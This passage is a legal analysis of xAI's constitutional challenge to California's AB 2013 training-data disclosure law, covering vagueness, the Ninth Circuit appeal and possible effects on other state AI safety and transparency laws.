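Other considerations favor California. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that laws regulating business can be less precise, because companies can study the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when the penalties are civil, as they are here. If the summary is commercial speech, xAI will have a harder time arguing for the strictest standard. In xAI's favor, a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law without intending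 to, so an honest misreading of AB 2013 would not be a defense.

Borderline cases alone don't make a law vague. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), another case xAI cites, the Supreme Court distinguished laws that are sometimes hard to apply from laws, such as a ban on "annoying" behavior, that don't establish what counts as a violation. xAI has to show that AB 2013 is more like the second kind.

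### "Dataset" and "data point"

AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point." xAI says a "dataset" could mean each collection a developer retrieves from a site like Creative Commons, or a category as broad as everything public on the internet. It says a "data point" could be as small as a single byte.

Bernal answered that xAI seemed "to understand and use with ease" the word "dataset" throughout its complaint. xAI also uses "dataset" and "data point" easily in its motion, where it describes a spreadsheet of addresses and emails as a "table of data points."

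This is a good answer to the claim that the words have no meaning, but people can use a word without agreeing on how to count the things it describes. For example, two people who know what a forest is could disagree about whether a map shows one forest or three.

Bernal's other point, that xAI hadn't alleged that "dataset" was ambiguous "by industry standards," is more persuasive. The Supreme Court said in *Connally v. General Construction* (1926) that a law can use technical words if the people it regulates know what those words mean. xAI could still try to prove that engineers disagree about the term, perhaps with testimony from several companies.

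### 100 words or 100 pages

xAI also complains that it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" must be "100 words or 100 pages." In its complaint, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, it asked whether a developer could give its source as "the Internet" or would have to name "state and federal court websites" or the "Library of Congress."

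Bernal conceded that the phrase was "not the picture of clarity standing alone" but pointed to the "precise list of information" that follows it. The list specifies which subjects a developer has to cover but is much less clear about how much to write on each.

"High-level" does limit what California can demand, though. A 100-page inventory of websites would not be a high-level summary in any ordinary sense. The phrase is almost no help to a developer trying to work out the least it can safely publish, but the maximum matters more to xAI because its main fear is having to reveal too much.

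xAI gives two narrower examples. It doesn't know whether explaining the purpose of its datasets means revealing its "internal strategies" for valuing them, or whether it can just say that the data makes its models more effective. It also asks whether it can answer yes or no about intellectual property. The text comes close to settling the second question, since it requires developers to disclose only "whether" the datasets include protected material. The first question is harder, because the law requires a "description" of how the datasets further the system's purpose. One sentence might be enough, but nothing in the law confirms that.

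### An open-ended list

The twelve topics follow the words "including, but not limited to." xAI argues that even a developer that covers all twelve has "no way of knowing what additional information" it must provide.

Bernal replied that Ninth Circuit precedent doesn't require a law to list any factors, so an incomplete list should be clear enough. The Ninth Circuit took that position in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a challenge to the No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from commercial flights. The government's criteria didn't specify which facts counted as evidence that someone was a threat, but the court held that this didn't make them vague. xAI cites the same case for the rule against arbitrary enforcement, although the travelers lost their vagueness claim.

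The comparison is imperfect because a list of factors guides an official's judgment, while AB 2013's list sets out what a company must publish. An official who considers an extra factor may still decide reasonably, but a company that has to publish an unlisted fact needs to know which one.

But California courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific items that accompany it. An unlisted requirement would then have to resemble the listed ones, so a developer wouldn't have to publish its source code or its engineers' salaries. California would also have difficulty justifying a penalty for omitting something the law never mentions.

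### "Train" and "development"

AB 2013 requires documentation about the data a developer used "to train" a system, but the summary in that documentation must cover datasets used "in the development" of the system. xAI says that developers use far more datasets in development than in training, and that it therefore can't tell which ones to include.

Bernal didn't resolve this. He wrote that he would need more evidence about what legislators intended and how the industry uses the two terms.

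California could argue that the summary is only one part of the documentation about training data, so it can't cover more than that data. xAI could reply that courts usually assume a legislature means different things when it uses different words. Both readings are reasonable, which makes the law ambiguous rather than vague, and a court can resolve the ambiguity by choosing one. It would be unfair to penalize a developer for guessing wrong before then, but that is a reason to excuse the developer, not to invalidate the whole law.

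### Licensed systems and the type of challenge

xAI's last objection concerns systems that a developer licenses or adapts from someone else, the question that Bernal declined to decide because xAI hadn't alleged that it had any.

Bernal read the case as an as-applied challenge, but in its motion xAI also argued that the law is vague on its face and called the case an "action seeking statewide relief." He may have relied on the complaint, in which xAI asked for an order barring enforcement of the law "against xAI," or on something xAI's lawyers said later.

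The mismatch probably made little difference. A facial challenge would have let xAI argue about the law in general, but the Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that people whose own conduct a law clearly covers can't complain that it is vague for others. AB 2013 clearly covers Grok. In *Kashem*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the travelers' as-applied claims and then declined to consider their facial ones. xAI's best reply is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that a hopelessly vague law isn't constitutional just because it clearly applies in a few cases.

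xAI may also have had a real example that it could have used. In August 2024 it added image generation to Grok with FLUX.1, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, before switching to a model of its own that December. Did xAI have to describe the data behind FLUX.1, which it hadn't collected and might not have been able to identify? Probably not, if each developer has to describe only the data it used itself, but a court could reasonably want to hear argument on the point.

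### Hard cases

The legal developer in our earlier example has crawled two million websites, downloaded a million court opinions and bought several collections of briefs, some of which turned out to be useless.

| Question | Does the text settle it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the crawl one dataset or two million? | Partly | No topic asks how many datasets there are, but the developer still has to decide how finely to describe its sources |
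| Is a court opinion one data point or thousands of tokens? | No | The law doesn't name a unit |
| Do exam questions used only for testing count? | Yes, they do | The definition of "train" includes testing |
| Do briefs that nobody ever used count? | Yes, they don't | Both phrases refer to data that the developer "used" |
| Do briefs used in a failed experiment count? | No | The developer arguably used them in development, but the released model never learned from them |

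Treating the crawl as one dataset makes more sense, because otherwise the developer would have to report two million first-use dates, which is too many for a high-level summary.

The count depends heavily on what the developer treats as a data point. If the million opinions average 5,000 tokens each, the developer has a million data points counting by opinion, or five billion counting by token. The law's one clue is that, for datasets with labels, it defines the "types of data points" as the types of labels. People usually label a whole photograph or document, which suggests that each one is a data point. Yet xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported their totals in tokens. A developer that states its unit gives readers an honest answer either way, and a judge seems very unlikely to penalize it for choosing the wrong one.

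The most difficult case is a failed experiment. Suppose the developer trained a small test model on some of the briefs, found that they made its answers worse, and left them out of the final product. If "development" includes such experiments, the summary has to cover data that never affected the model Californians use. Consumers would learn nothing about the product from that disclosure, and rivals could use it to avoid ideas that didn't work. A court that read the law in light of its purpose would probably exclude this data.

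### What other developers' notices suggest

The law firm Jones Walker observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted disclosures "without apparent difficulty and without litigation." The firm was discussing trade secrets, but California can make the same point about vagueness. If nobody could understand the law, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI itself presumably couldn't each have written twelve answers.

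However, publishing a notice shows only that a company guessed what the law requires. California hasn't approved any of the notices, and even CAIDP, which supports the law, describes OpenAI as "attempting to comply." The companies may have written similarly general notices because they read the law the same way, or because each wanted to reveal as little as possible.

The differences between the notices are better evidence for xAI. Three companies with excellent lawyers responded to the requirement for first-use dates in three different ways. This doesn't prove that the law is vague, since a company can also ignore a clear instruction. The law clearly requires "dates," and Anthropic's notice doesn't provide any.

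### How California could make the law clearer

The legislature could define the disputed terms or supply a form, as the European Commission has done. An agency could do the same by regulation, but AB 2013 doesn't authorize any agency to write regulations, so that would probably take another bill.

Bonta could act sooner by publishing guidance. His office already publishes similar guidance. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites one example, a 2025 advisory on how existing California laws apply to AI. A page of sample answers on the twelve topics would resolve most of xAI's questions.

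Under *Hoffman Estates*, federal courts have to consider how the officials who enforce a state law interpret it. But in *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the Supreme Court refused to rely on the Nebraska attorney general's narrow reading of an abortion law because that reading didn't bind state courts or local prosecutors. The same problem could arise here, since district attorneys could ignore Bonta's guidance and sue anyway.

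California already interprets AB 2013 narrowly, saying it doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets. That addresses xAI's main concern, but it leaves each developer to decide which facts are secret and what to publish instead.

Only California's courts can interpret the law with final authority. The Ninth Circuit could ask the California Supreme Court to decide a question such as whether "development" means more than "training," but only if the answer could determine the outcome of the appeal. Otherwise developers may have to wait for an enforcement case to settle it.

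### Vagueness on appeal

Vagueness has attracted little attention in the Ninth Circuit. Transformer still listed it among xAI's three arguments in July, but most of the public discussion of the briefs concerns speech and trade secrets. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology addresses only the First Amendment. It argues that developers can write their summaries in their own words, without any "language prescribed by the government." This helps California on compelled speech, but it also leaves developers with no official wording to copy.

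Bernal left xAI room to try again with better evidence. The company could submit a sworn statement from whoever wrote its December notice, identifying the datasets they didn't know whether to include and the questions they couldn't answer. It could also ask California in discovery whether the notice is sufficient. If the state's lawyers couldn't answer that after a year of litigation, xAI would have a much stronger vagueness claim than it had in March.

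## The appeal and what it could mean for other AI disclosure laws

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson asked whether citizens might reasonably want to know what goes into AI models. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information from companies ends, according to Popular AI.

xAI had already answered a version of Rawlinson's question. In its March brief supporting PhRMA, xAI accepted that people may want to know how AI companies train their models and on what data, but said the First Amendment protects its right not to tell them. So xAI can agree that the public's interest is reasonable and still argue that it isn't enough.

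Forrest's question is harder for California. xAI told the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle, a phrase from Judge Bea's dissent in *Stolfi*. It said a state might next require a carmaker to reveal that it thinks a rival's SUV is better than its own, or a clothing brand to publish what it spends on electricity.

Existing decisions limit what states can require, but still leave them a lot of room. The carmaker's view of the other SUV is an opinion, so a state couldn't defend that demand as a purely factual disclosure. The managers' political affiliations in Judge Smith's hypothetical in *X Corp.* are facts, but they aren't about the product. A state also needs a better reason than curiosity. The electricity example is harder to rule out, because nine days before the argument the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report emissions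 from the electricity they buy.

Questions at oral argument don't reliably predict the result. Even a judge who plans to rule for California would want to know where the state's power ends, because the opinion would have to explain that.

### How an appeals court reviews the order

The Ninth Circuit reviews the denial of an injunction for abuse of discretion. Applying the wrong legal rule counts as an abuse of discretion, and the appeals court decides questions of law for itself. It therefore owes no deference to Bernal's conclusions that a training data summary is commercial speech and that *Central Hudson* applies. It would set aside his findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong.

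An error by Bernal wouldn't necessarily help xAI. The panel can uphold his order for any reason the record supports, so if it thinks he should have used *Zauderer*, it can apply that test and rule for California. It can also return the case to him with instructions to apply a different test.

xAI's best procedural argument concerns who had to prove what. Bloomberg Law quotes Bernal's reference to the "heavy burden" on xAI of showing a likelihood of success. In its opening brief, xAI replied that California had asserted only one interest, consumer curiosity, and that Bernal had acknowledged this wasn't sufficient. It said he denied the injunction anyway, on speculation that the state might someday prove something better, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

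If that description is accurate, xAI has a good point, because the state has to justify a law that compels speech. But the person in Bernal's medical data example has a practical use for the information beyond curiosity.

*Stolfi* may also help California with the missing evidence. As xAI complained to the Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law without empirical evidence that price transparency lowers drug prices, relying partly on common sense. Bernal arguably asked more of California than *Stolfi* required. He left open whether the law would pass intermediate scrutiny, although xAI's brief to the justices says he considered a consumer's theoretical use for the information enough to pass.

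### Irreparable harm, compliance costs and delay

Because Bernal decided the motion on the merits, a panel that disagreed with him would still have to consider the other requirements for an injunction, or ask him to.

xAI could fairly easily show irreparable harm on its speech claim. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury, and courts have followed that rule since. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit went directly from finding that the speech claim was likely to succeed to ordering an injunction. Irreparable harm would be harder to show on the takings claim, because xAI might be able to sue for compensation.

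The cost of compliance adds a little to xAI's claim of irreparable harm. Businesses can't usually get an injunction just because obeying a law costs money. But in *California v. Azar* (2018), the Ninth Circuit treated a financial loss as irreparable because the plaintiff states couldn't recover the money from the federal government. xAI says it likewise couldn't recover its costs from California. However, an injunction can't recover what xAI has already spent on its December notice, and updating twelve short paragraphs for a new model shouldn't cost much. The argument works only if the law requires far more detail than xAI has given.

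xAI also waited a long time. Newsom signed AB 2013 on 28 September 2024, and xAI sued fifteen months later, three days before the law took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 January, when the law was already in force and its own notice was online. In *Oakland Tribune v. Chronicle Publishing* (1985), a dispute between newspapers, the Ninth Circuit said that a long delay in seeking an injunction implies a lack of urgency.

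xAI has a partial excuse. It could reasonably have waited to see whether California would publish guidance, and a court might have dismissed a much earlier suit as premature. X Corp. sued about a year after Newsom signed the content moderation law and still won its appeal. The Ninth Circuit also said in *Arc of California v. Douglas* (2014) that delay is usually only one factor and matters less when an injury is continuing or getting worse.

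However, if xAI had sued in early 2025, it would have had months to gather evidence about its datasets before the deadline. The delay caused some of the gaps Bernal found in March.

California can argue that being unable to enforce its own laws harms the state. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that argument in *Maryland v. King* (2012), when he let Maryland keep collecting DNA from people under arrest while the Supreme Court considered a challenge. But California has had eleven months to enforce AB 2013, and there is no public sign that it has. This suggests that a pause would do the state little harm, but also that xAI is in no immediate danger.

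The appeal itself doesn't suspend the law, so xAI would have needed an injunction pending appeal to be free of it in the meantime. The Ninth Circuit granted the US Chamber of Commerce one on 18 November 2025 against SB 261, California's law on climate risk reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the court issued no opinion, so nobody could tell whether it thought the Chamber would win or was only keeping the law on hold during the appeal. Companies waited almost a year for the court to explain its decision.

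### What the panel could decide

| Ruling | AB 2013 | Other AI disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm because xAI's evidence is too thin | Stays in force, and xAI can try again | Almost no effect |
| Affirm under *Central Hudson* | Stays in force, but California may need evidence at trial | States can require facts about products if they can show a real benefit |
| Affirm under *Zauderer* | Stays in force, with little left of the speech claim | Strong protection for factual disclosures |
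| Send the case back for Bernal to apply another test | Stays in force for now | Depends on the test |
| Reverse under strict scrutiny | California probably can't enforce it against xAI before trial | Serious risk, depending on the reasoning |
| Reverse on the takings claim | California can't make xAI reveal its secrets, and perhaps can't enforce the law against it at all | Little effect on laws that let companies redact secrets |
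| Reverse on vagueness | California can't enforce it against xAI until someone clarifies it | Little effect on laws with clearer definitions |

The first ruling would be the easiest to write for the trade secret and vagueness claims. xAI has to prove that it has a trade secret and that the law is too vague, so missing evidence counts against it. On the speech claim, California has the burden of justifying the law. To affirm on that claim, the panel would probably have to address which test applies and why California is likely to pass it.

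Even a complete win for xAI at this stage might not help other developers. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiff needs, and xAI asked for protection only for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to publish summaries. They could ask for the same relief, and a published opinion in xAI's favor would give them a good chance of getting it.

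The panel could also block only part of the law. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit found some provisions of the content moderation law likely unconstitutional and left the district judge to decide whether the rest could survive without them. If the judges objected only to the questions about why a developer used or cleaned its data, California could lose those and keep the other ten topics. Our illustrator would lose little, since the answers about purpose contained nothing about her drawings.

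### Three laws about AI safety

The ruling could affect laws that require very different information. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two will follow on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois's law is similar but will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

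A safety framework is a company's plan for assessing and controlling the worst risks from its models. SB 53 requires large developers to explain, for example, how they decide that a model is capable enough to be dangerous and what they will do about it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

These requirements resemble other kinds of regulation more than they resemble AB 2013:

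| What the developer provides | Who receives it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training data summary | The public | Ingredient label |
| Safety framework | The public | Climate risk report, or a chemical plant's safety plan |
| Incident report | A state agency | Accident report to a workplace regulator |
| Access for an audit | An independent auditor | Audit of a company's accounts |

### Why safety frameworks may be harder to defend

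A safety framework contains much more judgment than a training data summary. Suppose our legal AI developer grows large enough for SB 53 to cover it. It can look up how many court opinions it used for its AB 2013 summary, but its SB 53 framework has to explain how it would recognize a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. That requires making a prediction and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

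The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling is therefore a more direct threat to the frameworks than a loss in xAI's case might be. At oral argument in January, the judges were already looking for a line between standardized facts and reports that depend on a company's judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. In November they ruled against California, placing SB 261's risk reports in the second group. A developer could argue that a safety framework is the same kind of document, except that it covers catastrophes caused by AI instead of losses from floods and fires.

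A win for California could strengthen a later challenge to SB 53. If the panel upholds AB 2013 because it requires developers to disclose past facts about a product, a company challenging SB 53 would quote that reasoning and point out that the framework SB 53 requires is mostly about the future.

But California has stronger arguments for SB 53 than it had for SB 261. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so a safety law is more likely to survive strict scrutiny than a law that helps people choose a chatbot. SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A court could treat the framework as part of a regulation of dangerous conduct, just as a factory's written emergency plan is part of running the factory safely. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required law schools to help military recruiters, even though the help included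 sending emails, because the speech was incidental to the conduct.

A ruling for California would directly strengthen part of SB 53. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish basic facts such as its release date, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces. If a state can require a summary of training data, it can surely require these basic facts too.

### Incident reports, audits and trade secrets

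Incident reports go to officials rather than the public, and they describe past events. xAI distinguishes Oregon's drug price reports from AB 2013 because those reports go to an agency. If the panel accepted that distinction, it could strike down a duty to disclose information to the public without affecting incident reporting requirements.

The audits are even further from compelled speech, because they mainly require a company to let an auditor examine it. A developer might object on other constitutional grounds, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches of businesses. But if Illinois makes a company publish an auditor's conclusions, that requirement raises a separate First Amendment question, because the auditor's view that a safety program is inadequate would be an opinion, and the company might strongly disagree with it.

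A takings ruling would do much less damage to these laws. SB 53 allows redactions and keeps trade secrets out of the state's own public reports. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a takings claim, though they may also make the disclosures less useful. A ruling that the words "dataset" and "high-level summary" are vague wouldn't easily apply to laws that don't depend on those terms. Transformer also concluded that the takings and vagueness claims threaten other AI transparency laws less than the speech claim does.

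### How far a speech ruling could reach

Transformer warned that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the court applied strict scrutiny and AB 2013 failed. The risk to other laws would depend on the court's reasons for applying strict scrutiny.

If the judges decide that AB 2013 doesn't regulate commercial speech because two of its topics require a company to give its reasons, the ruling would threaten requirements for safety frameworks, which are full of reasons, but not ordinary product labels. The ruling would threaten disclosure laws well beyond AI if the judges instead accept xAI's theory that neither lower test covers a company that would rather say nothing. Sokhansanj writes that xAI's attempt to narrow *Zauderer* would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with common disclosure rules in finance, the environment, and health and safety.

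A panel of three judges probably can't adopt the broader theory. The Ninth Circuit's decisions on phones, sugary drinks, drug prices and, most recently, emissions all applied a less demanding test to at least some compelled disclosures outside misleading advertising. xAI can argue that its case differs from those, but it can't ask the panel to overrule them. Sokhansanj wrote in January that xAI's speech arguments seemed aimed at appeals courts and perhaps ultimately the Supreme Court, which could overrule those decisions.

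The decision would also bind only courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California but not New York or Illinois. Judges in those two states could find it persuasive, but they have their own circuits' precedents. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied the lenient test in 2009 when it upheld New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to put calorie counts on their menus. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, applied strict scrutiny in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006) and struck down a rule requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because the label expressed a disputed opinion about each game. Both decisions are consistent with a distinction between facts and opinions, and a court could treat a safety framework as either.

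The panel could also keep its ruling narrow in other ways. It could affirm in an unpublished decision, which wouldn't bind later panels. It could wait for the Supreme Court to act on Oregon's law. Or it could decide that xAI's failure to describe its own data matters more than any disagreement about legal tests. But several groups want a precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the court that its reasoning, "not merely its result," will shape the constitutional rules for AI governance, and xAI is just as interested in the reasoning.

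Even people who are worried about the case don't expect xAI to win. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that the courts would probably favor California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called xAI's chances "probably pretty low" but thought the consequences were serious enough to justify a large effort.

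Their prediction looks right for this panel, because xAI needs the judges to avoid following *Stolfi* and the climate ruling, and it has little evidence about its own data. Even a moderate ruling could make AI laws harder to enforce. If courts apply *Central Hudson* to every disclosure, companies can challenge each new law and demand evidence of its benefits. Rashkovich worries that enforcement would then stop and restart unpredictably while AI capabilities advance. SB 261 is an example of how that can happen, though AI models change much faster than climate risks.

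### The Supreme Court and the federal government

The greater danger to AI disclosure laws is probably *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug industry's petition about Oregon's law. Its speech question, as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), is whether a reporting requirement gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, so long as it aims to correct "product-specific" "information asymmetries." California defends AB 2013 on almost exactly that basis. If the justices answered no, the Ninth Circuit would have to reconsider the precedents that now protect the law, whatever the panel decides first.

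It isn't clear how likely the Supreme Court is to hear the case. Morgan quotes an estimate that the Court takes about 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it asks for the federal government's views. David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell found a rate of only about a third in a 2009 study. Both figures are far above the roughly 1 percent for petitions in general. If the Court takes the case after mid-January, it would normally hear argument in the term that begins in October 2027, so the uncertainty could last until 2028.

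The federal government has shown some sympathy for xAI's position. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. xAI sued California 18 days later. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and there are no public reports of the federal government filing a brief for xAI in this appeal.

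Oregon's case is more awkward for federal lawyers. Federal agencies require companies to disclose what is in food, what side effects drugs have and what risks investors face. If the government told the justices that such requirements need a compelling interest whenever they go beyond correcting misleading advertising, it would invite challenges to its own rules. It could avoid this by attacking only Oregon's demand that companies explain their prices, but that argument would not affect most of AB 2013.

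xAI has other chances to test its arguments. On 9 April 2026 it sued over Colorado's AI Act, and it has also sued Minnesota. Tech Jacks Solutions interpreted the California and Colorado cases as an effort to build constitutional precedent rather than just avoid two sets of obligations. As Colorado enacted it in 2024, the AI Act required developers of systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending to give their business customers high-level summaries of the types of training data. The wording is close to AB 2013's, but the audience is different, since a bank that buys a lending model is plainly considering a commercial transaction. Colorado is also outside the Ninth Circuit, so a judge there could reject *Stolfi* entirely.
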